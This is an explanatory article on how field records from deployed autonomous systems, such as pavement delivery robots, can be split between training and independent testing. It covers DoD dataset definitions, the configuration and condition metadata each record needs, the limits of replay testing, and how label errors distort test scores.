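# Reusing field data from deployed autonomous systems for training and for independent testing

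## Field data and the two uses that compete for it

Field data are the records a system produces while people are using it, rather than during planned tests or simulation. An autonomous system senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each move. Its field data may include camera and other sensor readings, the software's outputs, the commands sent to the motors, and a note of each time a person stepped in. Developers of vehicles, drones, robots, medical devices and software agents want these records both to improve the system, often by training its machine-learning models on them, and to test it on situations that actually arise.

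The two uses conflict because a record used to train a system is weak evidence of how that system will handle new cases. Someone therefore has to decide whether each record will be used for training or testing, and has to know enough about the record later to keep to that decision.

### Why both developers and testers want it

Planned tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, and there are a great many possible conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for US government test teams, lists ten weather factors, including temperature, precipitation, sun angle and visibility. Three settings for each factor would give 59,049 combinations, even without terrain, traffic or bystanders. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing from the Institute for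 Defense Analyses, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) say that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and AI-enabled systems.

Simulation widens the range of conditions, but a simulator contains only the kinds of wet street that its programmers put into it. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) relies on simulation because it cannot test every combat scenario live. But in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E also insists on checking simulations continuously, including against physical tests, and commits to collecting data from the operational use of early product versions for its own evaluations, which gives testers as well as developers a claim on field data.

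Developers want field data so that they can improve their models after deployment. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It describes fleets of cars that continually collect operational data to refine the models they run. Some of these cars record selectively, keeping the moments when the software and the human driver disagreed. Engineers then retrain the model on the new observations and evaluate it under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. This evaluation is difficult because, at first, the engineers may know the new conditions only from the records they have just used for retraining.

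### The route of one record

A hypothetical company runs 200 pavement delivery robots, five in each of 40 districts. Each robot makes 30 deliveries a day, so the fleet makes 6,000 a day and about 2.2 million a year. One rainy evening, a robot reaches a kerb covered by a film of water. The water reflects a street lamp, the vision software classifies the edge as level pavement, and the robot drops into a cycle lane and stops. A remote operator drives it back.

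The robot cannot store everything its cameras pick up, so a capture rule determines which moments it stores or uploads. Here, an unplanned stop triggers the rule, and the robot saves the half-minute before and after. It uploads the clip overnight. The company's storage system files the clip with the robot's configuration (the exact software, model, sensors, calibration, maps and settings it had at the time) and the operating conditions, such as the place, rain, light, traffic and the operator's part in the event. A person then watches the clip and attaches a label, the stated correct answer, which for these frames is "kerb edge here".

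The developers can then add the clip to their training data and train the next version of the kerb detector on it, or the testers can hold the clip back and run the next version on it. In either case, the company ends up with a changed system and some evidence about it, and a manager has to make a release decision, which is the explicit decision, based on test evidence, to let the changed system operate in the field. After release, the 200 robots run the new version and produce new records.

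Ordinary events can be divided between training and testing with almost no loss to either, since 6,000 deliveries a day supply enough dry pavement for both. But suppose a reflection hides the edge of a kerb once in 100,000 deliveries. The fleet then meets such a kerb about every 17 days, and records about 22 a year even if the capture rule catches every one. Developers would like all 22, because a model learns little from a handful of examples, but testers would like them all too. If they split them evenly, each additional failure among the testers' eleven lowers the score by nine percentage points.

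### Four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, defines four datasets that such a clip could go into. The manual governs operational testing (whether a system does its job under realistic conditions of use) and live fire testing (its survivability and lethality) for AI-enabled and autonomous military systems. It does not bind a delivery company, but its definitions are useful to anyone whose system learns from examples.

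Developers use *training datasets* to train a model for a specific application. These datasets may contain real data, synthetic data or both. The manual rules out using them to evaluate operational performance.

*Validation datasets* come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to see how well the model is learning and to tune its hyperparameters, the settings that control the learning process. According to the manual's glossary, developers also use them to choose the model's architecture and input features.

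Developers and testers use *test datasets* to assess the model's capabilities and limitations once its intended training is complete. These datasets may also come from the same population. Both groups share them so that they evaluate the model consistently.

*Independent test datasets* have "no common instance" with the training, validation or test sets, and the testers do not share them with the developers. These datasets should represent operational use and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. They should take account of the kind of data used in training but include new kinds of example, to show whether the system remains robust when conditions change.

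The kerb clip would affect the model differently in each set. As training data, it changes the model directly. As validation data, it can change the model indirectly, since a developer may choose a setting because the model then does better on clips like this one. In the ordinary test set, the developers can open the clip, find out what went wrong and write a fix for it. The independent test set is the only one in which they have no access to the clip.

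This difference is easy to miss in the glossary, which defines the test dataset and the independent test dataset in almost the same words. Both are data that the model did not encounter during training, but the independent entry adds that the developer and tester do not share the data. This matters because developers may have worked towards a shared test set for months, which could explain a good score on it. A good score on an independent set is much harder to explain that way. An independent test set is therefore test data that has not influenced development and that the testers withhold from the developers. Banning instances that appear in both the development and test data is not enough to ensure this, because two robots may film the same kerb a minute apart, and there are several other forms of overlap.

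Despite its broader title, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature there. It leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), generative AI and other advanced types until procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the kerb detector, which is a supervised model, but not a steering policy trained by reinforcement learning or a software agent built on a large language model. The four definitions can be applied to those systems only by analogy.

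No revision had changed this by the summer of 2026. In July 2026 the official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual under its original date with no change number (the Department of Defense now publishes as the Department of War). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records no revision of the parent instruction, 5000.98, since December 2024. Change is probably coming, however. In March 2026 DOT&E, the office that issued the manual, promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* (June 2026), a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons systems, and the manual cites the directive on that subject as part of its authority. Jordan and Sparrow also announced that a second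 edition of a separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems would cover generative AI and reinforcement learning. But by their account manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them, so a new guidebook would not in itself extend the manual's reach.

### Why a record cannot do both jobs

The case for keeping some field data away from developers rests on a short argument:

1. A test estimates how a system performs on cases that did not shape it.
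2. Using a record to improve a system lets that record shape the system.
3. Therefore, once developers have used a record to improve a system, the same record cannot serve as fresh evidence about that system.

Premise 1 follows from the reason for testing. The company wants to know how its robots will handle next month's kerbs, which cannot have shaped the present software. Past kerbs can stand in for them only if they are similar in the relevant ways, including that the software has not already adjusted to them. A model may overfit, meaning that it fits accidental features of its training examples. The Department of Defense guidebook lists overfitting as a cause of overconfidence in a system's performance. It describes a hypothetical vehicle whose vision component triggers a stop command whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Such a component would score very well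 on familiar pictures of stop signs. A kerb detector might similarly learn to rely on the yellow glint of one street lamp, and testing it on the clip it learned this from would not reveal the mistake.

Some arithmetic shows the size of the distortion. Suppose that the new version still misjudges 40% of kerbs with a hidden edge. The testers run it on 20 such records, none of which has influenced it. They should expect about eight failures, give or take two or so by chance. Now suppose that ten of the 20 had been in the training data and that the model gets all ten right. The expected number of failures falls to four, and the measured rate to 20%, half the true one. More generally, the expected result is

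(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*

where *s* is the share of test records that developers have already used, *p* the error rate on new cases and *q* the error rate on used ones. Collecting more records in the same mixture does not help. Forty of them would give a steadier figure, still centred on 20%.

A developer might dispute premise 2, because a single clip among several million may hardly change a model. This is a reason to call such a clip weak evidence instead of no evidence. But testers rarely know how much a given record mattered. To find out, they would have to train a second model without the clip and compare the two. The developers also chose the clip because they hoped it would have an effect. *Influence* covers any effect of a record on the system, not only through training but also through model selection, debugging or design. An engineer who watches the clip and then lowers the robots'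 speed on wet ground has therefore used it too.

This conclusion applies to a record only in relation to a particular system. The clip is still fresh evidence about a competitor's robot whose makers have never seen the clip, and about any version of the company's own software that the clip did not influence. The company can test the current version on the clip and then train the next version on it, and the test result stays valid for the version tested. The company cannot apply that result to the next version, or rerun the clip on the next version and count a pass as new evidence. It needs new records to test that version. This is one reason for the independent test dataset to grow over time, which the Department of Defense manual provides for.

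### What a used record can still show

A used record can still serve as a regression test, a known case that engineers rerun after each change to check that a fixed fault has not returned. The Department of Defense manual calls for regression testing but does not define it. Jordan and Sparrow expect that maintaining fielded AI systems will require both regression testing and monitoring.

Suppose the company has trained on the kerb clip and the fault has gone. Six months later, the developers compress the model to save battery power and rerun the clip, and the detector misses the edge again. This is strong evidence of a problem, and the earlier training doesn't weaken it, because the software has failed on a case it was trained on. A pass would be much weaker evidence, because it would show only that the detector still finds this edge in this recording, not how it would perform at another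 wet kerb.

Rerunning the clip more often does not close that gap. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, repeating identical test conditions yields some data on a system's variability but no adequate picture of its performance across the conditions it could meet. In another of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The vehicle would pass if engineers replayed the incident with the branches, so they would have to test it on other brown ground to discover the adaptation's side effects. Similarly, the delivery robots could pass the kerb clip by halting in front of anything shiny, then leave half their parcels undelivered whenever it rains. To find that out before release, the company needs recordings of wet streets that were not used to make the fix.

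## Recording the system's configuration and operating conditions

To test the robots on other wet streets, the company has to know which of its recordings show wet streets, and which robot and software produced them. It can't determine this from the pictures alone. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Data Strategy for Autonomous Systems*, a January 2023 memorandum, Brutzman, Blais and Norbraten describe data collection in robot experiments as "haphazard and incomplete". They are working on ways to archive a robot's mission orders together with its telemetry and sensor streams, so that others can replay a run and repeat the analysis.

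### The fields a record needs

The table gives an invented value for each of ten fields in the wet-kerb record, and a mistake that someone could make without that field.

| Field | Wet-kerb record | Wrong conclusion if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | Kerb detector 4.2, robot software 31 | Engineers count the failure against detector 4.3, which has never run on this street. |
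| Sensors and calibration | Front camera 0.6 m above the ground, tilted 10° down, last checked nine days earlier | Engineers retrain the model to cure a distance error that a knocked camera caused. |
| Map version | Map 118, with no kerb at this corner | Engineers look at today's map, find the kerb on it and conclude that the robot ignored its map. |
| Settings | Top speed 1.5 m/s; kerb alarm at 60% confidence | Engineers conclude that the detector found no trace of an edge, when it had put the chance of one at 55%. |
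| Operating mode | Driving itself | Engineers blame an operator's steering for a software failure. |
| Human involvement | Operator took over 20 seconds after the stop and drove the robot back | Engineers credit the robot with recovering by itself. |
| Place | North-east corner of one junction, to within a metre | Testers count five clips of one bad kerb as five bad kerbs. |
| Time | 18:42:07, 14 October | An engineer visits at noon and concludes that nothing there could cause a reflection. |
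| Weather and light | Rain, standing water, one street lamp lit | Engineers conclude that the detector misses this type of kerb in all weathers. |
| Task | Delivery, 6 kg on board | Engineers work out the stopping distance of an empty robot and conclude that it could have stopped in time. |

Operating mode and human involvement need separate fields because an operator can affect a robot without driving it, for instance by approving a crossing while the robot steers.

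The version field needs more than a release number. According to the Department of Defense manual, several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models, so the field has to identify the specific trained model, not just how it was trained. The manual also says evaluators should consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for other hardware. If the robots run a compressed copy of detector 4.2 and the engineers use the full copy, the two may give different results for the same frame, and the engineers could not determine the reason from the release number alone.

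### One picture, two distances

It might seem that calibration matters only to the people who maintain the cameras, since a picture of a kerb is a picture of a kerb. A hard case shows otherwise. Suppose two robots upload identical night-time pictures, each showing dark paving and one bright line, the kerb edge, 80 pixels below the centre of the frame. Both cameras are 0.6 metres above level ground and have a focal length of 800 pixels. One camera tilts 10° below the horizontal. The other has taken a knock and tilts only 7°. The distance along the ground to the edge is

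*d* = *h* / tan(*θ* + arctan(*y* / *f*))

where *h* is the camera's height, *θ* its tilt, *y* the number of pixels below the centre and *f* the focal length. In both pictures the edge lies 5.7° below the direction in which the camera points. For the first robot, this puts the kerb 2.13 metres away (0.6 / tan 15.7°). For the second, it is 2.66 metres away (0.6 / tan 12.7°).

The label "kerb edge here" marks pixels and is correct for both pictures, but a distance label has to differ between them. A robot that needs 2.4 metres to stop on wet paving still has room in the second picture but not in the first.

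Suppose the company loses the calibrations and trains a distance model on equal numbers of both pictures, labelled with the correct distances. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average, about 2.40 metres, which is wrong for both robots. More pictures of the same kind will not help, because they don't contain the missing information. The engineers have to give the model the calibration as an extra input, or use it to convert every picture to one standard camera view. They also need the calibration that was correct when the picture was taken. The knocked robot's file may still list 10°, so the table includes the date of the last check.

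Real pictures often contain clues to the tilt, such as the horizon, so two pictures taken at different tilts will rarely look exactly the same. But the dependence on sensor setup extends beyond tilt. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) traces a vehicle's blind spots, and the range and precision of its 3D detection, to which sensors it has and where they are mounted.

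### Why a log depends on the version that made it

The camera frames depend on the software version, just as the software's outputs do, so they are not neutral evidence. Detector 4.2 affected the robot's speed, its path and where it stopped, and therefore what the camera faced throughout the minute. Passers-by also reacted to those movements. The clip's existence depends on the version too, because an unplanned stop triggered the capture rule.

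Suppose a pedestrian was walking 1.5 metres behind the robot, both moving at 1.5 metres per second, while a cyclist approached in the lane. In the recording, the robot drops off the kerb, the cyclist swerves and the pedestrian stops at the edge. When the engineers run the new version of the detector, 4.3, on the clip, it finds the kerb early enough that the robot would have braked.

From that moment the recorded reactions no longer apply. A robot that slows steadily to a halt over 2.5 seconds ends up 1.9 metres short of where it would have been at full speed. The recorded pedestrian was following a robot that did not brake, so they keep walking and pass through the one that did. A scoring program would count a collision, though a real pedestrian would probably have slowed down or stepped aside. The recorded cyclist swerves around an empty stretch of lane. The engineers could set the program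 to ignore collisions from behind, but it would also approve a version that brakes so sharply that real people walk into it.

Engineers cannot replay the log to score the new version's driving beyond the point where it would have acted differently. They can still check whether detector 4.3 finds the edge of the wet kerb in each frame, because every frame is a real picture of it, although the later frames show views that the new version would never have reached. Shadow running (running a new version on live inputs without letting it act) has the same limit, because people in the street react to the version in control.

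### Replay and simulation in which others react

Researchers call replay *open-loop* testing. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines this as testing a model on fixed scenarios, where its actions do not affect what happens next. Such a test therefore cannot measure how errors accumulate, how road users interact or whether the vehicle can recover from a mistake. *Closed-loop* testing feeds each of the model's actions back into the scene, usually in a simulator.

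Some closed-loop tests simulate only some of the effects of the tested system's actions. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator generates camera views from the tested vehicle's current position, but other road users follow their recorded paths. This would give the braking robot the right view of the kerb, but the pedestrian would still walk through the robot.

If other people are to react to the tested vehicle, the simulation needs a rule for how they do so. A common choice for cars is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and its gap to the vehicle in front. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *nuPlan-R* that cars following this rule respond only to the vehicle ahead and behave uncooperatively at junctions, so they replaced it with a model trained on recorded traffic. To save computation, only the cars most likely to interact with the tested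 vehicle use the learned model, and the rest replay the log.

Their comparison shows how much the choice of simulated traffic can affect a planner's collision rate. They ran the same planner (the software that decides where the vehicle goes) for eight seconds at a time in different kinds of traffic. Its collision rate with other vehicles was 1.5% when they replayed the log, 2.3% under the Intelligent Driver Model, 1.5% with their own learned model, and 8.9% with another learned model that planned all its movements in advance and did not react. The learned traffic matched recorded near-misses better than the Intelligent Driver Model did, but nearly 5% of its vehicles left the road, while none did under the Intelligent Driver Model.

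A reactive simulation result needs a record of the simulation's configuration, including the version of the traffic model and which road users react to the tested vehicle. In the test from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025), cars respond to the tested vehicle but pedestrians stay on their recorded paths. For a pavement robot, which moves mostly among pedestrians, that test would be little better than replaying recorded data.

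### How well replay scores predict driving

The answer depends largely on what the replay score measures. The traditional measure is displacement error, the average distance between the path a model plans and the path the human driver took. It penalises a model for taking a different path, even a sensible one. When Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners, displacement error had almost no correlation with scores in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator.

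Scores based on collisions, road edges and progress did much better. The best replay score accounted for about 70% of the variation in the simulator's scores. Cao and colleagues' pseudo-simulation raised this to about 80%. In their method, a planner produces a four-second plan from a real recorded view, then plans again from artificial views that the researchers rendered beforehand around the point the human driver had reached. The views nearest to the end of the planner's first plan count most. This tests recovery from small deviations without running a full simulation. But both sides of the comparison are simulations, and according to Peng and colleagues, nuPlan's reacting cars typically follow the Intelligent Driver Model too. Some of the agreement may come from that shared assumption.

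In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores short plans against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive has the model drive whole routes in a simulator. The two benchmarks ranked the driving methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. But only eight methods had complete results on both, so a standard approximation gives a wide 95% interval for the correlation, roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The same model's Bench2Drive score can also vary by about five points from run to run, and most of the published scores came from single runs.

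In their breakdown of the replay score, progress along the route predicted the driving score well (0.83), while avoiding collisions predicted it poorly (0.45). The driving score also penalises slowness, and all eight methods had nearly perfect collision scores in replay, so the low figure does not show that replay is bad at predicting crashes. But replay can overrate cautious driving. SafeDrive had the best replay scores for collisions, road edges and time to collision but came fifth in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slow driving. A delivery robot that stops in front of anything shiny could likewise do well in replay.

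Wang and colleagues describe Bench2Drive's other road users as reactive, but Peng and colleagues list the benchmark as non-reactive. If Peng and colleagues are right, the 0.90 is weak evidence of how well replay substitutes for traffic that responds.

Replay may be more useful than these studies suggest for a company comparing successive versions of its own software. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which replay error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models, but the relationship did not hold between families. The delivery company could therefore use replay to discard weak candidates closely related to detector 4.2, but should trust it less after a change of design.

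Developers should also trust replay less for rare events, which are the ones they most want to fix. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, summarises a test with 28 kinds of safety-critical event. The best of 20 learned models handled 62% of the cases, against 81% for a planner with hand-written rules, and better replay scores did not reliably bring better driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested across several simulated towns and found even weaker correlations between replay scores and driving performance than earlier work had. The suspected cause was moments of uncertainty, and giving more weight to errors at those moments improved the correlation by 13% in one simulator. The paper also tested the approach on a small-scale physical platform, which is useful because most of the other evidence compares one simulation with another.

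The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating even the better replay scores as "proxy evidence". In the wet kerb case, a good replay score could therefore justify further testing of detector 4.3, but the release decision would need evidence from a setting where the pedestrian can react.

### What the documentation formats capture

Four kinds of document cover parts of this context. A *data card* describes a whole dataset. The Department of Defense manual defines it as explaining the processes and reasoning that shaped the data, such as their sources, the collection and labelling methods, and the intended use. A *datasheet* serves much the same purpose, with questions about why someone made the dataset, what it contains and who maintains it. A tester could learn from either document that the clips came from 200 robots in 40 districts, but the tilt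 of one robot's camera on 14 October belongs with the individual record.

The manual requires more than a card. Developers must define the "operational context, pedigree, history, and training dataset" within which they train a model. The test programme must document the data's context, along with metadata reflecting the environment in which the system will operate. Test plans must show how inputs and outputs have changed over time through data and model versions, and must separate real data from synthetic data. These requirements cover both configuration and operating conditions, but the manual does not list the fields to record, so two contractors could comply and still produce records that cannot be compared.

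ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), provides a detailed vocabulary for describing the conditions in which an automated road vehicle can drive. Its headings include the type, edge and surface of the drivable area, rainfall, illumination, connectivity and other road users, so they cover most of the wet-kerb scene. The standard also distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for (its *operational design domain*) from those it will meet where its owners deploy it, and from those around it at a given moment. A field record documents the conditions at a given moment, and comparing them with the design domain can change the diagnosis. If the company designed its robots for light rain and sent this one out in a downpour, retraining the detector addresses only part of the problem.

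ISO 34503 offers little on configuration. It puts the vehicle's internal aspects in an informative annex, which imposes no requirements. It also doesn't specify how to monitor operating conditions, so one company might take "rain" from a sensor on the robot and another from a weather station ten kilometres away. Separate entries for rain, surface and lighting could all be correct without recording a lamp's reflection in water, which depends on the relative positions of the lamp, water and camera. ISO still lists the first edition, from August 2023, as current.

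ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in series-production road vehicles. The final draft circulated for voting follows a dataset from safety analysis through requirements, design and checking to maintenance. This gives engineers a reason to record each field. For example, if the safety analysis identifies reflections as a hazard, the dataset requirements can call for wet scenes and metadata for finding them. Abbaspour and colleagues, whose framework follows the specification, include weather, lighting and road type among the metadata to collect. They regard existing standards as high-level guidance, so they propose their own measurable requirements. The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 remains in force, but ISO has marked it for revision.

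ISO 34503 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both for road vehicles, so a company with pavement robots would be using them voluntarily. It could take its weather and street terms from ISO 34503, follow ISO/PAS 8800 in deriving its dataset requirements, and summarise the result in a data card. It would probably still have to design its own fields for camera tilt, map version and operator takeover. The robot would probably have to fill these in when it saves each clip, because a later software update or repair may erase the only other record of them.

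## Measuring the quality of labels

A robot can record its own camera tilt and map version when it saves a clip, but not the position of a kerb it failed to see. A person or a program has to add that position later as a label. Testers count a system's errors by comparing its output with the labels, so a wrong label can make a correct output look like an error or hide a real error.

### Where labels come from

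Human annotators usually draw a box around each object and name its class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) splits this work into small tasks. Annotators put a dot on every possible object, then draw a box around whatever each dot marks, and at least 11 people choose a class for each box. The share of people who chose each class forms a *soft label*, such as 80% pedestrian and 20% cyclist.

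A company can also run a larger model offline, where it can use far more memory and time than on a robot. Abbaspour and colleagues say that such models reduce the cost of manual labelling, but that their unpredictable errors make the results slow to review. In a mixed approach, a model proposes outlines and people correct them. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33–36% saving in manual effort from SAM2, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, with accuracy close to that of manual labels.

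Software can use later frames to label earlier ones. For example, a reflection may hide the edge of a wet kerb until the robot gets closer, and software can then trace the edge back into the earlier frames. Some of those frames may show nothing that a person or a detector could recognise as an edge. Testers should keep these frames in the test, because the robot has to handle them, but should mark them. Otherwise engineers may keep retraining a detector when the robot needs another sensor or a lower speed.

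The outcome of an event can also supply a label. If the robot's motion sensor registers a ten-centimetre drop, there was an edge, even if the camera did not show one. This label takes little effort to collect, and its errors have little to do with vision, but it covers only the kerbs that robots fell off. An operator's takeover is another outcome that can serve as a label, but it may show only that the operator was cautious. No source can supply labels for events that the robots never saved.

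### What to store with a label

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes that work on automated driving. They sorted the annotation problems into 18 types. One expert objected to instructions 140 pages long. Another said that the guidelines never defined "relevant" pedestrians, that annotators were unsure about a pedestrian on a scooter, and that some approved automatic labels without really checking them. A third described datasets with no information about how the labels were made. Interviews like these identify the kinds of error that practitioners meet, but not how often those errors occur.

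For the wet-kerb frame, a useful entry might record that labelling model 9 gave "level pavement" as its proposed label, and that 11 annotators saw this label while working from version 6 of the instructions. Eight marked a kerb edge, two accepted the proposed label and one could not tell. A supervisor set the label to "kerb edge here" on 21 October.

Each label can be stored with the model that proposed it, the version of the instructions used, and each annotator's answer. If engineers later discover that a model misreads wet ground, they can find every label it proposed. If a later version of the instructions treats submerged edges differently, they know which labels to redo. Disagreement among the annotators' answers shows that a frame is hard to label, which a majority label alone would hide.

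The entry should record whether annotators saw a proposed class, because people tend to accept one when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues collected some answers with a proposed class and some without. The proposals influenced answers on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, but had little or no effect on KITTI, a driving dataset.

The company should also keep the old label after a correction, since earlier test scores depended on it. Otherwise, when a score rises from 95% to 96%, nobody can tell whether the detector improved or the labels changed.

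### How shared errors raise a test score

Suppose the testers use an offline model to label street recordings that contain 1,000 pedestrians. The robot's detector misses 50 of them, so its true recall (the share of pedestrians it finds) is 95%. The labelling model misses 40, so 960 pedestrians have labels.

If the two models' errors are independent, the detector misses 5% of the labelled pedestrians, or 48, and its measured recall is 912 out of 960, which is still 95%. But both models may miss the same people, such as those in dark coats or half hidden behind vans. If they have 30 misses in common, only 20 of the detector's 50 misses have labels. The test then leaves out three-fifths of the detector's misses, and its measured recall rises to 940 out of 960, or 97.9%.

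In general, measured recall is

1 − (*m* − *c*) / (*N* − *k*)

where *N* is the number of real pedestrians, *m* the number the detector misses, *k* the number the labelling model misses and *c* the number they both miss.

A much worse labelling model could give a more accurate result. Suppose one misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians, independently of the detector. The detector misses 40 of the 800 that are labelled, so measured recall is again 95%. So when testers measure recall, the errors that the labels share with the system matter more than the labels' raw error rate.

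The raw rate does affect the number of false alarms, because a scoring program counts a detected pedestrian with no label as a false alarm. The worse model would cause 190 such false alarms, while the model with 30 shared misses would cause ten. An engineer who opens one of these false alarms and sees a real person can add the label, but nothing prompts anyone to look for the 30 people whom both models missed.

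Shared errors can also hide an improvement. If the next detector finds 20 of those 30 people and otherwise performs the same, true recall rises to 97%. But measured recall stays at 97.9% and the 20 new detections count as false alarms, so a manager who trusted the scores would keep the older version.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The figure of 30 shared misses is hypothetical, and a company would have to measure its own overlap. Some of the clearest measurements of such overlap are of language models that developers use to judge other models' answers.

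*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The study also graded the models using one model's answers as the answer key, which overrated models less accurate than that one and underrated more accurate ones. A small detector on a robot will often be less accurate than the offline model that labels its data, so those labels are more likely to overrate the detector than underrate it.

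Adding judges may help less than expected when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis did not account for shared errors.

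Using a different type of judge may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different types of automatic judge made correlated errors. It could not determine why, but suggested similar training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes. These rates apply to judgements of text, so the delivery company cannot use them to estimate how often two vision models will miss the same pedestrian.

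### What studies of label error have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) gave early evidence that errors were common in test labels in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For each of ten popular datasets of images, text and audio, they used a model's predictions to flag labels that looked wrong, then showed the flagged items to five paid workers. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the 50,000 test images.

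Experts then checked a random selection of ImageNet photographs that the software had not flagged and found 16% of the labels faulty. This raised the estimated share of faulty labels in the whole set to about 20%. Many of the faults were mild. Of the unflagged photographs, 9% fit more than one label, and only 3% clearly belonged to the other class offered.

Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it almost reversed their order on the corrected images alone. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on those images under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. But part of the reversal may come from their method, because they used predictions from another model, ResNet-50, to decide which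 images to flag and which corrections to offer. This probably favoured ResNet-18, which has a similar architecture.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, software that searches driving data for objects that annotators failed to label. It looks for unlabelled objects that a laser-ranging model detects consistently from frame to frame, and ranks them by how plausible their size and speed are. The researchers searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects, 18 of which Fixy had ranked near the top of its lists. One scene is too little to establish Fixy's success rate. The researchers also found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Human auditors can miss the same objects as annotators; Fixy found a nearby motorcycle,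 visible for less than a second, that both the commercial annotators and the organisation's own auditors had missed.

More recent work tests automatic error finders against careful relabelling. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 missing labels and 156 badly placed boxes. The number of missing labels depended heavily on who counted as a pedestrian. It was 42 when they counted only large, clear figures outside the areas marked in KITTI as ones to ignore, and 683 when they counted everyone.

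They then tried software that compares labels with a detector's output. Under one set of criteria, the labels contained 330 errors, and the software found at most 186 with one detector and 260 with the other. Under looser criteria, it missed up to 66%. It missed errors mainly because it can only propose a missing pedestrian if its detector has found one, so shared blind spots limit both the search for errors and the test itself. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports better results, including on real errors, from software trained on artificial ones. But in their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues found that methods that did well on artificial errors did poorly on real ones.

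Correcting labels hastily can make them worse. In the 2025 study, asking 11 people only "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors, and the low-quality methods added more errors than they removed. The researchers got better labels by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, then collecting extra answers where people disagreed. This took about 78 seconds of work per box instead of 38.

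The 2026 study relabelled four datasets. Experts then counted the objects that each version of the labels had missed in 600 random images from each of three datasets and in all 500 validation images from the fourth, Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

| Dataset | Missed by original labels | Missed by new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
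| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |

KITTI's original rate is so high partly because the experts also counted objects in the areas that users are meant to ignore. Each expert reviewed different images, so the figures do not show how much experts would disagree. Even so, the new labels, which had gone through several rounds of human checking, still missed between 4% and 12% of objects.

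### Whether noisy labels are good enough for testing

Northcutt and colleagues recommend prioritising label quality in the test data over the training data when the budget is limited. This makes sense for random errors. If annotators mark some kerb edges slightly too high and others slightly too low, a model trained on thousands of clips can largely average out the mistakes. But if 3% of the "kerb edge here" labels in a test set mark flat paving, a perfect detector would score only 97%, and more clips from the same annotators would not raise that limit. The company could not use this set to show that its robots find 99% of kerbs.

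Systematic errors damage training as well. If a labelling model always misses people in wheelchairs, a detector trained on its labels may learn to ignore them. If the same model labels the test set, the detector loses no marks for doing so. (A labelling model can also pass on the influence of any test clips in its own training data.)

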